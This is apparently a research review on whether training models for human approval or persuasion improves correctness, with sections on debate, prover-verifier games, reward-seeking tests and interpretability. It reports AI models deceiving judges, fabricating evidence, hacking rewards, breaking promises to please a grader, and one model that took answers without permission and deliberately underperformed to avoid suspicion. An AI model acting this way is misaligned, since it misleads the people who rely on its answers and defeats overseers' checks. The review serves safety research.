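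### Approval from judges with little time

Developers usually train models by rewarding approval, and Wen and colleagues tested the effects of this on reading and programming tasks. They trained two models on the reading task, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar answers and the other with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

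People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. To measure how often people accepted wrong outputs, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate could not rise just because training had fixed the blatant mistakes.

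| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in judges' error rate, in points | +15.6 | +7.4 | +14.4 |

The commonly quoted increases, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are percentage-point differences between the first two rows. Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs.

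If we assume that correctness stayed constant, we can also use the last two rows to estimate how often judges accepted correct outputs. Accepting more programs raises approval, but it raises judges' errors if the extra programs are wrong and lowers them if they are correct. In the programming task, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so judges must have accepted correct programs about as often as before. The same reasoning suggests that they accepted correct reading answers about 10 points less often under the task-specific reward and about 2 points more often under the general one. These estimates suggest that training made wrong answers in particular more convincing, beyond any general improvement in presentation.

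After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges found them harder to read and relied on their own tests. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full test set but was clear enough for the judge to find the mistake. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote. The judges didn't try less hard on the later programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on each earlier one. But there were only ten judges, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant.

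Wen and colleagues also ran the control, in which correct outputs were rewarded. Correctness rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the approval rewards. So the training method could improve correctness when the reward was based on it.

### What the model and the reward could see

In the reading task, however, the approval reward had little chance of improving correctness. Chandna and colleagues discovered that the reward models never received the passage, and that the model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of it, about a tenth of the average length and usually too little to determine the answer.

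| | What the model saw in training | What determined the reward | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading task | The first tenth or so of the passage | The argument, without the passage | People with the whole passage and three minutes |
| Original programming task | The problem, cut short about a third of the time | The two easiest tests | People with ten minutes who could run their own tests |
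| Repaired reading task | The whole passage | The argument and the whole passage | Nobody, as the re-run measured only accuracy |

Hiding the passage from the reward model brings the gap between the two acceptance rates close to zero, so the approval gradient does almost nothing to improve correctness. Training could still improve the argument, and it did. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and arguing for it.

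Accuracy rose to 72% in the repaired run, where both networks had the whole passage, but stayed close to chance in the run where the researchers cut the passages again. In both runs, the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering. Chandna and colleagues say reward hacking disappeared even with the cut passages, but they count it only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. A model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays near 50% wouldn't count, although Wen and colleagues had reported that pattern.

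The re-run also covered only the reading task with the general reward model, and each attempt took eight high-end processors about three days. It had no human judges, so it can't show whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They might have, since 28% of its answers were still wrong. The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues think the cut problems and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

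The critics published their critique with a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the passage from the reward models on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The researchers neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving the human judges, so they still regard its deception as unintended. They add that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

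This reply is partly convincing, because a reward from someone who can't check the source is realistic and nothing in the training mentioned the people who later judged the answers. But withholding the passage from the model is different from withholding it from the judge. An overworked judge is a reason to worry about a model that knows the answer or could find it. A model that has read a tenth of the passage can usually be right only by luck, so training can improve little besides its argument.

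The original experiment therefore shows that some rewards make wrong answers more convincing while leaving correctness flat, which is enough for training-signal separability. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training on approval does the same, and the critique doesn't settle that either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that commercial systems that learned from users' feedback have already done so. They dispute how far this experiment shows that ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings has the same effect.

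The dispute also bears on whether the model internally represented its answers as wrong. On most reading questions it couldn't have, because it was never given the relevant text. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behavior in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained models. For the reading task, this may be because the activations didn't contain the right answer.

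### A prosecutor rewarded only for convincing the juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward persuasion directly, in a game where they could check claims against a fixed record. They built the game from 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model plays the prosecutor, who receives a list of the evidence and has three turns to argue for conviction. Its instructions include a requirement to be honest about what it presents. A larger model plays the juror and states the probability of guilt after each turn.

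The prosecutor's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third turn, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for using the right output format. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the prosecutor's claims are true. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors with 4 billion and 8 billion weights for 100 steps. They used a neutral juror, who starts at 0.5, and a stubborn one, who starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming evidence.

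Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 and the larger one by 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Over the 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although every trial in the collection took place before 1914.

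Fabrication was more common with the stubborn juror than with the neutral one. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor fabricated evidence in nearly every game with the stubborn juror and in 73% with the neutral one. The fabrication also carried over to games the prosecutor hadn't trained on, in which it had to sell a house or give nutrition advice.

The juror was a model that had been told the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that whatever it revealed was always true. An invented exhibit therefore counted as much as a real one, and the juror had no record to check it against. Most people would probably have questioned the video. Wei and colleagues also compared their trained prosecutors using a second model as the juror and found similar trade-offs between persuasion and misconduct, but they did not test human jurors.

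This may explain why fabrication seemed to make arguments more persuasive here, when Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that it did with people. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 games, adjusting for how strong each case was. Fabricating evidence, distorting it and dictating the juror's conclusion were among the strategies most closely associated with a larger change in belief, but some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, were too. The reward didn't distinguish between legitimate and deceptive strategies, so training could favor whichever was easiest to learn.

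The game measures correctness only as faithfulness to the evidence. The prosecutor always argues for guilt, so the results don't show whether it could still tell a guilty defendant from an innocent one.

### Recognizing a fabrication and refraining from it

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutor model could recognize its own fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each of three checkpoints, at steps 0, 50 and 100, and asked the model at each checkpoint whether the claims were true of the case. They either asked directly or replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question.

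Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, perhaps because they included things like the video. But given the same claims, later checkpoints accepted more of them as true. Every version also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deliberate and others are mistakes the model doesn't notice, and that training weakened its ability to notice them.

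But all the claims in this test were false, so the test can't distinguish a weaker ability to spot fabrications from a greater tendency to answer "true" to any claim.

Alongside the persuasion reward, Wei and colleagues trained the model to label real, invented, altered and paraphrased evidence. It became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, yet used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before (the 11 of the 42 strategies that distort information or coerce the juror). This suggests that failing to recognize fabrications was not the main reason the model fabricated evidence.

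Penalizing the strategies had the opposite effect. In this version, an auditing model read each game, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points of reward for each misaligned strategy it used. After 200 steps, the two prosecutors used 57% and 55% fewer of these strategies than at the start, but their ability to recognize fabrications did not improve significantly. Recognizing falsehoods and refraining from misconduct thus responded to different kinds of training, and improving one did not improve the other.

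The recognition training may even have made the problem worse in one respect. A prosecutor that invents evidence without recognizing that it is invented fits the unknowing case. If it keeps inventing evidence after learning to recognize inventions, it has moved closer to the knowing case.

The penalty also reduced persuasion. The change in the juror's belief grew by only 27% and 26% over training, compared with 76% and 132% in the original runs. Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones, which include fabrication. The compromise was better when the prosecutors first practiced on clean examples from a stronger model. They then used 72% and 61% fewer misaligned strategies, and the change in belief grew by 31% and 49%. Without a penalty, the improvement from clean examples faded as the prosecutors trained for persuasion, even when their prompt listed the forbidden strategies. Some prosecutors'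 reasoning identified which strategies were forbidden, but they used them anyway.

The same model audited the strategies both to set the penalty and to measure the final results, so a prosecutor could in principle have learned to hide misconduct from it. This is less likely given that human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, some of which came from prosecutors trained with the penalty.

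### When an opponent can answer

The juror in these trials heard only one side. A defense lawyer with the same list of evidence could have pointed out that there was no video. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses one of the answers. In this setting, making the models more persuasive can make the judge more accurate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could read the passage and the judges could not, but a tool marked whether each quotation appeared in the passage. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were 76% accurate, compared with 48%. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, without using the correct answers to do so, the judges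 became more accurate.

Wen and colleagues' reward models also lacked the passage, but they had neither an opposing argument nor verified quotations. A judge can therefore do without the passage if something else in the setup puts false claims at a disadvantage.

An invented example shows what an opponent changes. Each side's argument has a strength, and the judge's probability of choosing a side depends on the difference between the two strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Without an opponent, the judge compares the argument with a fixed strength of zero. In this example, practice raises the strength of arguments for the right answer from 1.0 to 2.0, and for the wrong answer from 0.5 to 1.2.

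| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted, no opponent | 73% | 88% |
| Wrong answer accepted, no opponent | 62% | 77% |
| Right side wins the debate | 62% | 69% |

Without an opponent, practice makes the judge accept more arguments for both right and wrong answers. If half the arguments are for right answers, the judge's overall accuracy stays at about 55%. In the debate, the same practice makes the judge more accurate because it helps the right side more than the wrong one. This is plausible when the right side has more real quotations to find and the wrong side has more to explain away. If practice helped the wrong side more, the judge would become less accurate.

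Other experiments mostly support this contrast. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate, but more skilled consultants made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested the effect of updating the models' weights. Judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates, but there was no such relationship for models trained to persuade without an opponent.

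*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier work. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on reading questions where only the debaters could see the passage. On tasks without hidden information, including mathematics, the results were mixed.

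## Testing what training for correctness does to persuasiveness

In the opposite experiment, researchers reward a model only for answers that pass a check, then test whether people can still assess what it writes. If better reasoning automatically produced better explanations, a developer with a good checker could mostly stop worrying about whether people can assess the model's answers.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched an answer key, apart from a small penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways. Its solutions grew longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even though they still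 ended in the right answer.

Human judges then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They were reliable on solutions the model wrote before this training, but slower and less accurate on those it wrote afterward, especially for problems the model often got wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if people can judge it correctly, so legibility is closer to the sensitivity measure $d'$ than to persuasiveness. Lower accuracy among the judges doesn't necessarily mean that they approved more wrong solutions, since they may only have rejected more right ones. The time limit also matters, because judges have half as much time per line when a solution is twice as long. Rewarding correctness greatly improved the answers but did not make good solutions easier to recognize.

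### Training a prover against a verifier

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues had tried on simpler tasks in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover uses the same weights for two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. It should convince the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role.

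The game aims at two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Completeness means that $C$ and $a_1$ are both 1 for the helpful prover. Soundness means that $a_0$ is 0, even when a prover tries to raise it.

In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier's reward is higher the better it classifies an even mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover must always earn more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and when two solutions both fit, it must earn more for the more convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers can be any functions, the equilibria of the game are exactly the cases with completeness and soundness.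 Training real networks is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

In practice, they changed the prover's reward. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0. \end{cases}$$

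This reward puts being convincing ahead of being right. A helpful prover that writes a correct but unconvincing solution gets −1, while a wrong solution with $V'=0.5$ gets −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the theory's first condition in this way. When they instead gave a flat penalty to every solution that didn't fit its role, training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognizing the style and learned little about mathematics. A tiny classifier could indeed tell the roles apart throughout the run with the flat penalty. Under the reward above, it could do so almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last.

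In each round of training, a fresh verifier learned from correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds' provers, and then a fresh prover trained against it. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool later verifiers.

The sneaky solutions also improved. An early one about a lemonade stand discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives, yet the small verifier gave it a high score. A later one concerns two flatmates who need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It adds up the rooms correctly, explains why they must round up to whole gallons, and splits the cost evenly. But it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution is sound, which makes the mistake hard to find in under a minute.

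### What happened to the human judges

In the main human study, 75 judges made 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did as well on these as on solutions from before training, although the model now solved far more problems. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version, so they couldn't have improved just by accepting more. In Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment with rewards for approval, judges got worse at this kind of task.

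The comparison between rounds isn't perfect. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues had to drop about a third of the problems because a prover's attempts were all correct or all incorrect, so later judges may have faced a somewhat different mix.

Judges' accuracy fell from round to round for the sneaky prover. This result comes from a pilot study with only ten judges, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The judges saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have worked against it.

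If both results hold, what fools or helps a small model tends to have the same effect on a hurried person, which Kirchner and colleagues found surprising. The result depends on the verifier's size, though. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing budget worked well, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced babble. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

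They also removed the roles and the answer key from the prover's reward, leaving only the verifier's score. The prover could then learn to convince the verifier with mostly wrong solutions, as in other training for persuasion alone. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but another part of the pilot found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think they may have overstated it, because their prover had to work out the answer in the same text that it wrote for the reader. A person would also do worse if they had to solve a problem by writing a clean proof from the first line.

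### A solver and a translator

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes this handicap by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver aims for the right answer by any method, and the translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it.

The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, its weights stay fixed. The translator then plays a version of the prover-verifier game, again in two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid it. In the table, $v'$ is the number of standard deviations by which the verifier's score for a translation exceeds the group average.

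| Faithful translator's output | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the solver's answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps it, with a score at or below average | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps it, with a score above average | $+v'$ | $-v'$ |

The bottom right cell discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes very convincing. The sneaky translator gets $+v'$ for a wrong answer that scores above average and −2 for anything else.

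Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator, and an even smaller model as the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school test problems, the results were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on the test problems, so the first two trained systems could hardly have differed in accuracy. The gap of 0.1 percentage points is one problem. Kim and Lee got the 22.3% from their own run of the ordinary game, in which the prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. They say this could be another main cause of its low score. The gap of about 35 points therefore doesn't measure how much correctness and checkability conflict as goals.

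Kim and Lee did no human study, so we don't know whether the translator helps people. They report that its output generally became shorter and more structured from round to round, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Both results are encouraging, but a short, well-structured account of a wrong answer may also convince more people. The solver is still wrong 43% of the time, and the faithful translator is meant to preserve those wrong answers too. In training, an answer key determined whether a convincing translation was rewarded or penalized, but in use the translator would have to detect the solver's mistakes without one.

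The experiment shows that developers can split the two training goals. They decided in advance that one set of trained weights would handle the answer and another the presentation, much as in the imagined checked network with its two modules. The experiment doesn't show how a single network does both jobs when one reward trains the whole network at once. Such a network might use the same circuits for both, or it might develop a division very different from a solver followed by a translator.

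The ordinary game provides only weak evidence on this. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, as the sneaky prover got better at giving wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the two provers shared weights.

### Reward models with separate scores

Developers can also try to make the split in the reward. ODIN, a reward model from 2024, produces two scores from one shared network. The two scores together have to predict which of two answers people preferred. Training pushes one score to correlate with answer length and the other not to. The developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the other, which they treat as a measure of quality.

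This takes care of length, but people's preferences can mix correctness with many other things. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is

$$y = q + 0.5\,\ell + 0.8\,p,$$

where $q$ is correctness, $\ell$ is length, and $p$ is everything else that makes an answer look rigorous. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and $p$ is unrelated to the other two. The weights are invented. If a reward model learned $y$ perfectly and then removed everything that correlates with length, its correlation with correctness would change as follows:

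| | Full score | Length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length unrelated to correctness | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Right answers tend to be longer (correlation 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.64 |

In the first row, removing length helps a little, but all of $p$ remains in the score meant to measure quality, so a model trained on that score can still raise it by looking rigorous. In the second row, removing length makes the score less accurate, because length helped predict which answers were right. Style-controlled leaderboards have the same two problems.

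Later reward models are trained on separate human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and predict each one. This helps if the ratings are in fact separate. But a rater who can't check an answer will rate its correctness by how correct it looks, so that rating also depends on $p$. Adding outputs to the reward model can't fix this. The reward model, like a probe, needs some examples that the judge gets wrong and somebody else has labelled correctly, and checked answers can provide them.

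### Whether a model learns the task or the check

Even when every reward comes from a check, the model may learn to work out what the check rewards instead of what is right. As long as the check makes no mistakes, both strategies get the same training score, as do the direct translator and the human simulator.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for the difference. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs. The test changes this belief and measures whether the model's behavior changes to match.

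They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. They didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognize that it was being tested. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how a model behaves, so the model couldn't simply imitate behavior it had read about.

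The experiment needed two parties with opposing wishes. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's wishes at a time. When a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and it adopted the style.

If $R_1$ is how often a copy uses a style when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it does so under the opposite belief, the measure is

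$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model favours the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party, and the measure mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a capabilities training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four sets of tasks they examined most closely, but the results were mixed in the other two.

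Choices about loops and quotation marks have no right answer, so the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the task. In this test, the documents present the grader and OpenAI's leadership as being in conflict.

| Share of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
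| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| $\Delta$ | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behavior. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. In one selected example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests and that they would fail, and then made the promise and broke it.

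No judge read or rated an argument in these tests, so they don't measure persuasiveness. They concern the motive in the knowing case. A model that has learned to look for what its grader rewards might do the same with a grader that is easy to fool, such as a busy person, as Højmark and colleagues expect. They also cite an incident in which the two goals conflicted in an unusual way. According to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model got hold of the answers to a task without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious.

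The tests can't prove that reinforcement learning caused the shift. Later versions of o3 may absorb the documents better, or have more time to recall them because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and found none that accounted for the results. More direct evidence comes from models trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and only 15 for the one trained to cheat.

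The habit also seems to have limits. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes versions of the same two models that learned to cheat on many kinds of coding tasks. They cheated elsewhere too, but sometimes ignored shortcuts obvious to the researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in those ways too when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

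So a test without a visible grader might miss the problem, while a test with one might not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that by the end of capabilities training, some models' reasoning about tests and graders had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

The developers did not set out to reward either the unreadable solutions or the attention to graders. Several works from 2026 explain such side effects with ideas from evolutionary biology, where a trait can become more common because it tends to occur with another trait that helps survival.

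*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar z$ is the share of outputs that have it. A training step raises or lowers each output's probability according to its weight $w$, and $\bar w$ is the average weight.

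Suppose that half of a model's solutions work through the problem twice, and that 60% of these are right, compared with 40% of the rest. A training step gives right solutions a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8. The average weight is then 1.04 for solutions that work through the problem twice and 0.96 for the rest, so the share that work through it twice rises from 50% to 52%. Solutions get longer on average even though the reward depends only on the answer. This may be how Kirchner and colleagues' model came to solve every problem in several ways, although they didn't test this explanation.

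In a toy version of the theory, *Trait Hitchhiking* trains a very simple model on a reward that depends only on the quality of its actions. As the equation predicts, traits that correlate positively with quality become more common and those that correlate negatively become rarer. A trait that no action shows at the start can't spread. For persuasiveness, this means that training on checked answers will make solutions clearer if clear solutions are right more often, and less clear if unclear ones are.

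Developers can use such predictions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasting which behaviors will grow during reinforcement learning from how common each one is beforehand and how much reward it tends to bring. These forecasts were better than those based on frequency alone. The developers then used filters and reward changes to suppress undesired habits, such as unnecessary formatting and heavily templated answers. Some of these habits belong to the general polish of the approval model.

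Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes more generally how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first.

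An invented example shows why a variety of environments could matter. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 0.5 in one environment and does nothing in any other, while working out what the grader rewards raises it by 0.1 in all of them. If the first environment is the only one, the trick is five times as valuable. With 20 environments, the trick adds only 0.025 on average, so working out what the grader rewards is four times as valuable.

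But careful reasoning about the problem itself also works everywhere, so if every check is sound, variety alone is no reason to expect reward-seeking. Flawed checks give a reward-seeking model an advantage, just as a judge's firm false beliefs did in the approval model.

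## Testing whether the two use different parts of the network

To test for mechanistic separability, researchers have to intervene inside a network and measure both persuasiveness and correctness after each intervention. Training experiments can show that a reward improves one without improving the other, but they don't show which parts of the network changed.

### The test and its controls

Researchers first need to identify a candidate part of the network for each ability, such as a set of neurons, a direction in the activations, or a set of attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another). For persuasiveness, they could compare activations for pairs of arguments for the same answer, one that judges accepted and one that they rejected. For correctness, they could compare activations for right and wrong answers written in the same style. Without this matching,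 the accepted arguments might also be right more often, and the persuasiveness candidate would partly track correctness.

They then intervene on one candidate, measure both abilities, and repeat with the other. It is best to measure the two on separate tasks, because an ablation that makes more answers wrong also changes what the judge reads. The network could answer one set of questions freely, which gives its accuracy, and argue for assigned answers on another set, half of them right, which gives the two acceptance rates. These invented results would be a double dissociation:

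| Intervention | Accuracy | Arguments for right answers accepted | Arguments for wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Ablate the persuasiveness candidate | 69% | 62% | 31% |
| Ablate the correctness candidate | 48% | 78% | 50% |
| Ablate as many random neurons | 69% | 79% | 49% |

The last row is a control. Any intervention disturbs a network somewhat, so an effect counts only if a random intervention of the same size doesn't produce it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes such a control for a learned direction linked to correct answers. In Qwen2-7B, steering along a random direction changed accuracy on 617 questions by −0.8 percentage points, and steering along a direction at right angles to the learned one changed it by −0.3, both well within chance. Another control is to intervene at a different location. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*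 (2026) reports that steering a model's stated confidence had no effect at the token right after the one suspected of storing it.

Random ablations also help control for the possibility that one task is harder than the other. Researchers can ablate 1%, 2% and then 5% of the neurons at random, and plot accuracy against acceptance. The resulting curve shows how accuracy and acceptance fall together under general damage. An ablation is selective only if its result lies clearly off this curve, and a double dissociation needs one result on each side of it.

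Researchers can also control for fluency by comparing only equally coherent outputs, since garbled text is both unconvincing and hard to mark as right. They should repeat the test with new questions and new judges, in case the candidate parts are specific to one kind of prompt.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn against the common practice of ablating part of a network by setting its activations to zero. Activations are seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing them gives later layers unfamiliar input, and the resulting damage may have little to do with what the ablated part does. A few neurons also have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and disturbing those harms almost everything the network does. Replacing activations with those from another ordinary input is safer. Even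 then, an ablation shows only that a part is necessary for a task, and other parts may be just as necessary.

### Orthogonal directions, separate circuits and independent control

Researchers support the claim that two abilities are separate by showing that their directions are orthogonal, that their circuits share few components, or that an intervention can change either ability without changing the other. Only the last is a double dissociation, and each of these findings can hold without the others.

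Two directions $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal if they are at right angles. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to orthogonal. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each point between layers, so a typical cosine between two random directions is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore what we'd expect from two directions that have nothing to do with each other, and also from two badly estimated ones.

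Even vectors for the same behavior can be almost orthogonal. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B, using seven kinds of prompt for each. Vectors from the same examples but different prompts had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average they steered the model about equally well. A low cosine between a persuasiveness vector and a correctness vector might therefore be due only to a difference in prompts.

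Steering along one of two orthogonal directions can still affect what the other controls, because later layers can combine them. Let $p$ and $q$ be the amounts of activation along the two directions, and suppose that accuracy depends on $q - 0.5p$. Steering along the first direction changes $p$ and leaves $q$ the same, but it affects accuracy.

Two properties can be controlled independently even if their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose one property is read along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.8, 0.6)$, so their cosine is 0.8. Adding $(0, 1)$ raises the second reading by 0.6 and leaves the first unchanged. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) applies this idea to two confidence vectors in Gemma 4 31B, splitting them into a shared part and remainders, then steering with the remainders. A test of persuasiveness could likewise remove from its vector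 whatever it shares with the correctness vector and steer with the rest.

If one circuit works out an answer and a separate one builds the argument from it, damaging the first may impair both the answer and the argument. Conversely, two abilities can use the same attention heads and still respond to different interventions, because each head outputs many numbers.

### The closest experiments

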